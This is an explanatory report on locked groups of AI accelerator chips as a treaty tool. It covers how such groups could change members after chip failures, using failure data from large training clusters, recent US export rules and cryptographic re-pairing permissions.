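# Who may change the membership of a locked group of AI chips, and how

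## What is a locked group of accelerators, and why must its membership change?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used in artificial intelligence, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers train their largest models on many thousands of these chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange data. Several researchers have asked whether states could use this reliance on data exchange to enforce a treaty limit on AI training. Their idea is to let each chip exchange data at high speed only with the other members of a small, fixed group, called a locked group. Even an owner with a building full of locked groups could not join them into one large machine.

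No accelerator with such a lock is publicly known. There are only a handful of proposals, along with cryptographic techniques that engineers already use for other purposes. The proposals leave open how a group's membership should change when chips break, when cloud companies hand them from one customer to another, or when owners move or sell them. A group whose membership could never change would shrink with every broken chip, but the lock would be useless if the owner could change the membership freely. A usable lock therefore needs re-pairing, a way to change a group's membership that the owner cannot carry out alone. The most natural tool for this is a re-pairing permission, a digitally signed message that instructs chips to accept a stated change of membership. The issuer is the body whose signature makes the permission valid.

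### Why large training runs need fast links

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Usually, each chip or small set of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. At every step, each copy produces a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction each parameter should move. The chips average their gradients, mostly waiting until the average arrives, then apply the same correction to every copy and begin the next step.

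These lists are long. A model with 100 billion parameters has a gradient of 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per entry. Sending one gradient takes 4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, and about eighteen and a half days at 1 megabit per second. Real clusters split these transfers and overlap them with computation, so the figures do not predict training time, but they show how much link speed matters. All three speeds appear in the proposals below.

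Running a finished model (inference) needs much less bandwidth between groups than training does. If one group of chips can hold the whole model, only text needs to go in and out. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), a link of 1 megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends links between groups that are fast enough to pass tokens but too slow for training.

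Limiting group size could in this way limit training. Chips suit the purpose because they are physical. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is in one place at a time and very few manufacturers make them. According to their report, some of the clusters behind frontier models have more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A lock that limited groups to a few hundred or a few thousand chips would keep them far below that size.

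The lock would not set an absolute ceiling on the computation in a training run, though. That total is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Ansari discusses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then 100,000 chips reach the threshold in about three days, 1,000 chips in about 290 days, and 100 chips in about eight years. Because the lock limits only how fast an owner can train, the drafters of a treaty that relied on it would have to choose a group size at which forbidden runs take too long to be worth starting.

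### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the fixed set in January 2024. It is a group of chips, often called a "pod" in the literature, whose membership is settled in advance, chip by chip. Each chip may connect at high bandwidth only to the other chips in its group, and its links to everything else are slow. O'Gara and colleagues write that the design would rely on a hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip on which all its other security checks depend. The chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and would stop working if they found any. Ansari describes a similar idea that came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls. It would limit any communication outside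 a pre-authorised pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a limit inspired by the fixed set but places it outside the chip. Special networking equipment would have a physical switch with two positions, one for very low bandwidth (for example, 1 megabit per second) and one for normal bandwidth (400 gigabits per second), so that an inspector could see which was in force. Because this limit applies to cables and ports, a technician could presumably swap a broken chip behind it without any cryptography. However, the lock would be only as good as the inspections and seals that protect the equipment.

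O'Gara and colleagues set out an adjustable cap as the alternative to the fixed set. It limits how many partners a chip may have instead of listing them by name. Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity and verifies the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the cap. The chips check the cap periodically, and if that body has lowered it, they restrict or shut down communication until they comply.

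Limiting how many direct partners each chip may have does not limit the size of the cluster. If each chip were allowed two partners, engineers could still connect a thousand chips in a ring, with every chip linked only to its two neighbours, and a ring is a common arrangement for averaging gradients. A useful cap therefore has to cover every chip in the connected cluster, including those that are not direct neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this is difficult because network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and a server's main processor may have no view of the cluster's overall layout. A fixed set avoids the problem if every member holds the same list, because the group is then closed to other chips.

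A fixed set and an adjustable cap handle a failed chip differently. Suppose one chip in a group of eight fails. In a fixed set, each of the seven survivors holds a list that includes the dead chip but not its replacement, so somebody has to change all seven lists and give the new chip one of its own. An owner might try to use any channel that allows this to add a ninth chip, or many more. Under an adjustable cap, the survivors have room for one more partner, and any genuine chip can take the place without new authorisation, but it is difficult to know that the old chip has really gone. If unplugging a cable were enough to free a place, an owner could rotate chips through the group at will.

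O'Gara and colleagues leave this problem open. They write that any solution would have to let operators swap out units periodically, since chips and networking equipment in large clusters fail at a "non-negligible" rate, and that this "may be a particular challenge" for the fixed set. Their open research questions include whether there is a secure way to update the list of permitted chips so that operators can replace broken hardware. They also ask whether flexible caps or lists are possible at all without weaknesses that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit, so the problem applies to the adjustable cap too.

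### Signatures, identity keys and attestation

To change a list safely, a chip needs to tell a genuine permission from a forged one. Digital signatures are a standard cryptographic tool for this. A signature is a number, sent with a message, that only the holder of a secret private key could have computed. Anyone can check it using the signer's linked public key, which everybody may have.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this works. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Let 2 stand for the message "chip 9 replaces chip 5". To sign it, the issuer raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. A chip that receives the message and signature raises 29 to the published power 3, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 2. This matches the message, so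 the chip accepts it. If the owner changes the message to "chip 10 replaces chip 5", represented by 4, the check still gives 2, so the chip rejects the message. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret 7 from the factors of 33. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to work out the secret number from them with today's computers.

The group must also verify that the newcomer is chip 9. Each chip has a device identity key, a private key that never leaves the chip. An existing member sends the newcomer a random number, the newcomer signs it with this key, and the member checks the signature against chip 9's public key. The number is new each time, so replaying an old signature won't pass the check.

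Even a genuine chip 9 may not be safe to admit. If its owner has replaced its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, the chip could pass the identity test and then ignore its list. Attestation addresses this by having the chip produce a signed statement about its identity, firmware and state. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a security module on the device creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign measurements, such as which firmware is loaded. Whoever checks the statement can then confirm that the measurements came from that device.

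Much of this already exists in commercial hardware. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports that a separate processor can check. Verifying signatures also takes little silicon. Ansari cites a design by James Petrie in which a security block with its own signature-checking circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

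For these checks to work as a lock, the chips must also withhold data from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each chip encrypt everything it sends to other chips, so that whoever controls the decryption keys controls which chips can work together. The H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but the much faster NVLink connections between GPUs would probably need their own. If manufacturers did not add them, chips could challenge each other at random intervals to prove their identity, though O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure.

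All of this depends on the private keys staying secret while the chips sit in the building of an owner who may want to extract the keys. Cloud companies sell attestation to customers who worry about other customers, but a treaty would have to rely on it against governments with physical access to the chips and well-equipped laboratories. Ansari judges the gap between the commercial and treaty standards to be substantial, though narrowing.

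### How far along the idea is

Ansari's paper is the most direct assessment of readiness. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Ansari rates restrictions on networking inside the chip as "speculative", meaning that they have no clear path to implementation. External limits on cluster size, which are closer to the physical switch described above, are rated "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The difference seems reasonable, because the H100's NVLink provides the fast connections inside a pod, but nobody has built the enforced restriction on traffic that leaves it.

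There is also serious doubt that slow links will keep preventing large training runs. Newer methods let each group train alone for many steps before comparing results with the others. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that fixed-set mechanisms may bring "modest near-term benefits" but that their long-term value is increasingly questionable.

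How much this matters depends on the speed the lock allows. If each training step takes 10 seconds and groups exchange results, again 200 gigabytes, only once every 500 steps, a link of 1 gigabyte per second adds 200 seconds to every 5,000. That is a delay of 4 percent, so the lock achieves almost nothing. At 1 megabit per second, the exchange still takes eighteen and a half days for less than an hour and a half of work. Compression would narrow that gap, perhaps by a lot. Ansari found no published quantitative analysis of which limits would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing, and without one it is hard to say how useful a locked group would be.

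### A near-use in American export policy

Governments have come close to using a related idea once, in a draft US rule on AI chip exports that Reuters saw in early March 2026. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence under the draft. A small installation could qualify for an exemption if the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, monitored the chips and the recipient agreed to run software that prevented them from linking with other chips to form a cluster. This was much weaker than a fixed set, since it relied on the buyer's agreement to use software and not on a lock in the hardware. But it had the same purpose of letting small groups of chips go where large clusters could not.

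The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, which quotes an official calling the earlier discussions "preliminary". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the department gave no reason in its official notice.

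A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by remotely using data centres in third countries. The rule limits how much computing power a data centre may provide without a licence to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which TechCrunch converted to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no requirement for software that blocks clustering.

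Two features of the November rule are still relevant to locked groups. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Regulators therefore already have to decide when separate machines count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also explains that chips already in place can need a new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes. The rule handles such changes through licences and paperwork, whereas a locked group would have to handle them in the chips themselves.

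### Three events that force a change

The most obvious of these events is failure. A chip stops working, or becomes so unreliable that the operator removes it, and the group needs a replacement to keep its size. Reallocation happens while every chip still works, as when a cloud provider finishes one customer's job and wants to combine the same chips differently for the next. In relocation, a chip moves to another site or another owner. It must permanently leave its old group before it joins a new one, possibly in a country with different rules.

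## How often do chips fail and need replacing?

Of these three events, failure is the only one on which operators have published much data. Most of them count interruptions to training runs, though, and many interruptions don't lead to a chip being replaced. The largest runs with published counts had roughly 3 to 10 faults in the chips themselves a year for every 100 chips. Technicians probably replace a smaller share of chips than that, but no large operator appears to have published the number. At these rates, a world with one million locked chips would probably need at most 90 to 250 replacements a day, and it is safer to plan for 250.

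### Failure counts from large clusters

The best-known count comes from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, and over 54 days the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 58.7 percent (about 246 stops) to GPUs. The GPU figure includes 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs and 17.2 percent for GPU memory, together about 198 stops. Because one faulty chip can stop the whole run, the log of a long run is a fairly good record of serious faults.

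Failure rates can differ a lot even between clusters of the same design. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) and one with about 8,000. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, the larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day and the smaller one had 2.34. A failure was counted when a server dropped out, or when a job failed at around the same time as a critical hardware check raised an alarm. On the same scale, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions.

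Kokolis and colleagues also report that technicians replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, possibly because its workloads put more strain on them. This is one of the few published remarks on actual replacements, but it only compares the two clusters and doesn't give a replacement rate for either.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta, for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The causes it lists add up to 678 interruptions. GPU memory accounts for 155, the GPU's computing circuits for 50, and the small, fast memory inside the GPU for 8. Another 122 came from devices on PCIe, the connection that joins GPUs, drives and network cards to a server's main processor. Faults in the computing circuits fell from the leading cause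 to the fourth after Meta addressed specific failure modes and became quicker to isolate faulty GPUs.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of failure, which includes software errors and the engineers' own changes to code, and reports very different results. It covers 778,135 training jobs over three months. Of roughly 55,000 incidents, only 188 were GPU memory errors and 76 were unavailable GPUs. By far the largest group, with 19,968 incidents, was errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, which can come from a broken chip or a mistake in the code. When the team investigated 62 cases of one common symptom, illegal memory access, they traced 21 to infrastructure and 41 to user code. An issuer therefore could not treat an error message as proof that a chip had failed.

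The most detailed failure record for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, is small. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200 GPUs in 63 eight-GPU servers. Over 55 days the operators recorded 17 failure events, and in 10 of them the GPU's driver reported an error in the GPU or its NVLink connections. Comparable counts for Nvidia's newer racks, which join 72 chips by NVLink, do not seem to be public.

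### Which faults require a new chip

*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training quickly, separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first need a reset, repair or replacement. Whether the same chip comes back matters for a locked group because a restarted chip still holds the same device identity key, so its partners can check it again and keep using their old list.

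Restarts fix a large share of failures, but that share varies widely. Across 19 ByteDance jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues found that trying again resolved 22.70 percent of failures. Removing a machine that live checks had flagged resolved 32.52 percent, and undoing recent code changes resolved 9.20 percent. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73 percent of failures.

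Some faults need a stronger remedy that still leaves the chip in place. In Lablup's cluster, a contained memory error required restarting the program, an NVLink error required resetting the GPU, and a GPU that had dropped off its server's internal connection required rebooting the server. Resets and reboots can take a long time. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs in the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer over 855 days. In one incident, after an error in a GPU's built-in control processor, the server took 23 hours to finish its remaining work and reboot. The same chip then returned, so a locked group would have needed no permission.

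Other faults lie in the equipment around the chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and rack switches fail each month and 0.051 percent of those switches have a critical error or crash. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that most NVLink faults came from failed NVLink switches, not from the GPUs at either end. Technicians can replace a cable, a network card or a host processor while leaving every AI chip in place.

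Such a repair needs no permission if the lock's list names only accelerators. If the chips also check the identities of switches or host processors, replacing one of those would need a permission too. NVLink switches fail fairly often, so a designer would have good reason to keep them off the list.

When a fault ends a chip's service, replacing the chip requires permission unless the replacement is already a member of the group. Memory failures are a common cause. An H100 or B200 has its main memory in the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot replace one without the other. The chip has spare rows of memory and switches to one when a row fails. According to Lablup, eight uncorrectable failures of this kind in one bank of memory trigger a warning that the GPU needs replacing.

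Lablup describes only one GPU replacement in detail, and that GPU never produced one of the driver's error codes. Over about 55 days, it replaced 254 faulty memory rows with spare ones, all because of errors that the hardware could correct. Eventually its server stopped recognising it. An issuer that required a particular error code before approving a replacement would have refused this one.

Researchers disagree about how much memory errors contribute to GPU failures. Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware, but memory is the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's newest data. Chip generation may explain part of the difference. Cui and colleagues drew their main results from the older A40 and A100, and *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, though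 those H100s also had more than twice as much memory.

Operators also remove machines that technically still work. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" servers that kept causing failures although they passed the usual checks. The GPU was the root cause in 28.2 percent of cases, the largest single share. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so its team excludes them from large training runs. These judgements are sensible, but they make the number of chips an owner wants to replace partly a matter of choice.

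### What technicians swap

Operators often remove healthy chips along with a failed one, because they want to restart the job quickly and diagnose the fault later. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, on 60 servers with four more in reserve. When hardware failed, the team replaced the entire server, which held eight GPUs, with a reserve server. Wan and colleagues write that when ByteDance's system cannot quickly identify the faulty machine, it may remove a set of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty.

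In a 72-chip rack, the natural unit to replace is a board or tray. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 as 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, plus nine trays of NVLink switches. In the closely related GB200 version, each compute tray contains two boards with two GPUs each, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Replacing a board changes two chip identities, and replacing a tray changes four. If the whole rack is one locked group, replacing a tray also means updating the membership lists of the 68 chips that stay.

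Kokolis and colleagues expected systems like the GB200 to change the unit of repair from the server to the rack. This probably means that the whole rack stops working while a technician replaces one tray. If all 72 chips were replaced after every fault, then at a fault rate of 9 percent per chip per year, the average chip would be replaced six or seven times a year, which nobody could afford.

Whether a replacement changes a locked group's membership depends as much on the size of the group as on the size of the part replaced. If each group is one eight-chip server, replacing the whole server doesn't change any membership list, because the new server arrives as its own complete group. Permission is needed later, when a repair shop replaces a GPU in the old server. If a group has hundreds of chips, replacing any server or tray in it changes its membership immediately.

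In a three-month ByteDance training job on 9,600 GPUs, the system resolved 143 incidents by removing machines and restarting. If each incident involved only one eight-GPU machine, that makes 1,144 chips, or 12 percent of the cluster in three months and, at that rate, nearly half in a year. Most of those chips were probably healthy, so a rule that required new membership for each one would create far more work than replacing only the failed chips. This is one reason to admit spares in advance, which a later section discusses.

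Lablup's cluster has already had a mild version of this problem. After a hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the affected servers could not rejoin the pool and automatic restarts kept failing for hours. The operators solved this by moving to floating licences, which a pool of machines shares. A locked group could not do the same, because its purpose is to tie membership to particular chips.

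### How many permissions a day

No source directly gives the number of permanent replacements, so any estimate has to start from faults. The Llama 3 run had between about 198 and 246 GPU faults, depending on which categories one includes. A middle value of 220 faults in 54 days of training works out to about 1,490 faults a year on 16,384 chips, or about 9 for every 100 chips. If every fault led to a replacement, one million locked chips would need about 90,000 replacements a year, or about 250 a day.

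This figure overstates how many chips need replacing, because many faulty chips return to service after a reset and some fail more than once. In Lablup's records, the ten cases with driver errors involved only seven servers, one of which failed three times. The count omits a few chips, such as those that operators remove before a fault interrupts a job, but these are unlikely to outnumber the chips that recover.

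The newest large data set gives a lower figure. It shows 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.84 per server per year. GPU memory and computing faults cause 31 percent of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, as in Meta's earlier clusters, these faults affect 3.3 percent of chips a year. At that rate, one million chips would need about 33,000 replacements a year, or 90 a day.

Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, but their own rate of 2.3 would give only about 29 failures a day. The estimate almost exactly matches the rate of 6.50 from Meta's older research cluster, so it may come from there. If it is right for new hardware and GPU faults make up the same share of failures, there would again be about 250 replacements a day.

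Small clusters give a much wider range of failure rates. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week during the training of Bloom, an earlier language model, on 384 GPUs. The table converts each count to the same scale and treats every fault as one replaced chip.

| Data | What it counts | Share of chips per year | Per day for one million chips |
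|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 chips | GPU and GPU memory faults (about 220) | 9% | 250 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 chips | GPU memory and computing faults (213) | 3.3% | 90 |
| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, 384 chips | GPU failures (one or two a week) | 14–27% | 370–740 |
| Lablup, 504 chips | GPU and NVLink errors from the driver (10) | 13% | 360 |
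| Lablup, 504 chips | The GPU replacement described in detail (1) | 1.3% | 36 |

The last two rows cover the same cluster over the same 55 days, but their rates differ tenfold because one counts faults and the other counts replaced chips. One replacement is far too few for a reliable rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, which are similarly ambiguous because many, but not all, of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

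These numbers assume one permission per failed chip. If technicians replaced a whole four-chip tray for each fault, 250 faults a day would change 1,000 chip identities. If they replaced eight-chip servers, 2,000 would change. The number of permissions would stay at 250 if one signed message could cover all the chips in a repair. The number also grows in proportion to the number of locked chips, so ten million chips would need up to 2,500 permissions a day. Reallocating chips between cloud customers would require additional permissions, and could require many more than repairs do.

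### Bursts

In real clusters, failures come in bursts. In the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate was about 2.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day in quiet periods and as high as 17.5 at its worst. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in one period, and faulty network links on a small number of servers drove up the rate in another. If chips failed independently of each other, demand for replacements would be steady. With an average of 250 a day, it would exceed 300 on only about one day in a thousand.

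Most of the documented waves of outages would not have required new chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes power problems that made the entire fleet unusable several times, but the provider promptly fixed most of the affected servers. Delta had eight system-wide outages, including one after a tornado disturbed the power supply, and Cui and colleagues attribute none of them to GPU errors. Wan and colleagues simulate rare switch failures and assume that 32 machines with 16 GPUs each drop out together. The 512 missing chips would presumably all still work. An issuer that received 512 replacement requests after such an event should ask why the old chips could not rejoin the group.

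A bad batch of chips would cause a spike in replacements. Meta has had a related problem with storage drives, where a firmware bug caused a growing number of failures. If 2 percent of one million locked chips shared a manufacturing defect and their owners replaced all 20,000 within a month, that would add about 670 permissions a day to the usual 250, bringing the total to nearly four times the normal load. A flaw in the lock itself could be worse, because chips with the same firmware might lose contact with their groups at the same time.

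Cooling faults would produce a shorter, more local burst. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* notes that high server-room temperatures can overheat GPUs and cause memory and NVLink errors. Most of those chips would recover once they cooled. But if a hall with 50,000 chips overheated and 2 percent were permanently damaged, one owner would need 1,000 replacements at once, as many as the world normally needs in four days.

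New clusters are a more predictable source of failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* reports that fixing recurring faults cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. If a treaty required locks only on newly made chips, every locked cluster would start out new, and the issuer would face its highest failure rates while its own procedures were still untested.

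## How can a group change members without opening the lock?

Each of those replacements would have to change the partner list on every surviving chip without letting the owner add chips at will. Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for this. For accelerators, researchers have described how an encrypted cluster could form, how a signed licence could work only once, and how a licence could expire. The rest, including membership versions, swapping one chip for another and retiring the old chip, is inferred from standard cryptography.

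In the most promising procedure, the issuer first signs an order to replace one named chip with another. The remaining chips then switch to new encryption keys that the removed chip never receives, and any membership that the issuer does not renew lapses within days. This procedure keeps the group closed as long as the chips' own protections hold. Its weakest point is the removed chip, because a chip that looks dead may only be unplugged.

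### How an encrypted cluster forms

The closest published design is the "encrypted cluster formation protocol" that James Petrie and Onni Aarne describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It gives each accelerator a guarantee processor, a small processor that outsiders can audit and that checks whether the chip follows agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects it. The protocol has seven steps:

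1. Somebody, presumably the operator, declares a network graph, which states which devices will send data to which others and gives each device a unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which its own chip must send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an external governance system that must also approve the connections, or from a table stored locally.
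4. It generates a random session key, a temporary key that encrypts everything its chip sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They may also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. Each recipient loads the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt its incoming data.

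Even if an owner ran cables from an outside chip to every member of such a cluster, the outside chip would receive only unreadable data.

The protocol uses public-key cryptography, which is slow, only to hand over the session keys. It encrypts the bulk of the data with AES-GCM, a fast standard method that also reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, though dedicated circuits could do this work instead. With AES-GCM, a sender must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, so a chip that loses track of its counter in a crash should start again with a new session key.

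### Outside approval or a stored table

In the external version of step 3, each guarantee processor requests permission from the governance system to send data to the devices on its list. The request can include limits on bandwidth or time. If the system approves the request, it returns the recipients' public keys and an approval certificate, a signed statement that permits the connections. Regulators could then require every cluster to report its configuration before it starts work, which Petrie and Aarne think could be useful for international coordination. But no cluster can start while the governance system is unreachable.

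In the local version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in its own table. The chip manufacturer would typically supply this table, as Nvidia already does for customers who check attestations at sites without an internet connection. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them. No outside party has to be online, but the table shows only which chips are genuine. If it lists a million chips, an owner can declare a graph that joins any number of them.

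A locked group could combine the two versions. Each chip's table would hold only the members of its own group, so the group could restart a job at any time without anyone's approval. Changing the table would require a certificate from outside, which would serve as the re-pairing permission. Petrie and Aarne do not explicitly describe this combination, although they mention that encrypted links could confine a training run to a limited number of GPUs, much as a fixed set does. The approval check in step 6 would also have to be compulsory. Otherwise, a chip with a broken lock could send data to honest members that never checked whether it belonged to the group.

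The membership list cannot always leave out failure-prone switches. Some data-centre switches add up gradients as they pass them on, and Petrie and Aarne point out that such a switch would need its own keys, like any other device in the cluster. The list would then have to include it. If the chips do all the gradient averaging themselves, the switches can forward encrypted data without reading it, and the list can leave them out.

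### Why every removal needs new keys

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromises one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and can use them to read those devices' transmissions or forge new ones. In a 64-chip group where every chip exchanges data with every other, each chip holds the session keys of the other 63.

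For a treaty limit, the danger is that the owner could load the 63 keys into an unlocked machine outside the group. That machine could decrypt the members' traffic and send data in their names, so it would work as an extra, unlisted member. Eavesdropping itself hardly matters, because the data usually belong to the owner anyway. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent. This would expose forged messages, but the machine could still read the traffic.

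Deleting a chip from the group's lists isn't enough to remove it, because its stored keys would still work, and a failed chip is the one most likely to leave the building and end up in a laboratory. Every remaining chip has to generate a new session key and send it to every member except the removed chip. Replacing one chip in a group of 64 takes 64 new keys, each encrypted for 63 recipients, or 4,032 encryptions in total. Each chip performs only 63 of them, so the work is small for a group of this size, but the total grows with the square of the group size and reaches 999,000 for 1,000 chips.

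New keys help only against a chip that leaves the group. If the owner has extracted the secrets of a chip that stays, that chip will receive the new keys along with the other chips.

### A model from encrypted group chats

Messaging apps face a similar problem when someone leaves an encrypted group chat. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (RFC 9420), by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, sets out a standard solution for groups of two to thousands of members.

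MLS divides a group's history into numbered epochs. In each epoch, the members share a secret from which they derive their encryption keys. Changing the membership takes two kinds of message. A proposal names a change, such as adding or removing a member. A commit puts one or more proposals into effect, raises the epoch number by one, and supplies fresh random material for the next secret. A removed member cannot decrypt that material, so it cannot compute the new secret. A newcomer receives a separate welcome message that lets it join the new epoch but not read earlier messages.

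Much of this would suit a locked group. One commit can contain both a removal and an addition, so a replacement takes effect in a single step. Members reject a commit if its epoch number differs from their own, so nobody can reuse an old commit. A member that has seen a valid proposal, such as a removal, must send a commit before it sends any more data. An outside party can also make proposals if the members already hold its public key. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an automated service that proposes removing inactive members. The issuer of a re-pairing permission would have a similar role, except that its approval would be compulsory.

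MLS also arranges the members in a tree, so the computation needed to agree on a new secret grows only with the logarithm of the group size. For 64 chips, the tree has six levels, and replacing one chip would take roughly ten encryptions for the surviving members instead of thousands.

*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, describes a protocol that protects group messages against eavesdropping, tampering and forgery. The main difference from a locked group is who the attacker is. MLS is meant for people who want to keep outsiders out of their conversation, whereas the owner of a locked group controls all its members and may want to let more chips in. MLS has no maximum group size and lets one device belong to many groups. Any member can add or remove others unless the application imposes its own rules, and a newcomer can even add itself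 if a member publishes the necessary information. A locked group that used MLS would have to prevent newcomers from adding themselves, require the issuer's signature for every change, and run the protocol in protected hardware, where the owner could not copy the group's secret.

### What a re-pairing permission contains

No published accelerator design seems to specify what a re-pairing permission contains. The version here borrows from MLS and from a proposal for licensing individual chips. That proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would place thousands of small security blocks throughout each chip. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence and then lets its part of the chip do a limited amount of work.

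Suppose group 40 consists of chips 1 to 64 and is at membership version 11. Chip 17 fails, and the owner wants to replace it with chip 903.

| Field | In the example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Group 40 | A permission that only adds a chip would work in every group at version 11 |
| Old membership version | 11 | A chip that had missed an earlier change could apply this one to an outdated list |
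| New membership version | 12, with a fingerprint of the new list | Chips with different lists could treat each other as members of the same group |
| Chip removed | 17 | The change would add a 65th chip instead of replacing one |
| Chip added | 903, with its public key | The owner could fill the place with any chip, including one with a broken lock |
| Size limit | 64 | A series of additions could enlarge the group |
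| Expiry | Seven days after signing | The owner could save the permission and use it much later |
| Fresh random numbers | One from each of the 64 chips in the new group | A chip that had lost its stored version could accept an old permission |
| Signatures | The issuer's | The owner could write its own permissions |

The fingerprint is a short number computed from the full list of members, and any change to the list changes it. Chip 903 has never received the list, so it needs the fingerprint to check that a copy is correct. The copy can then come from anyone, including the owner. MLS uses the same technique for new members.

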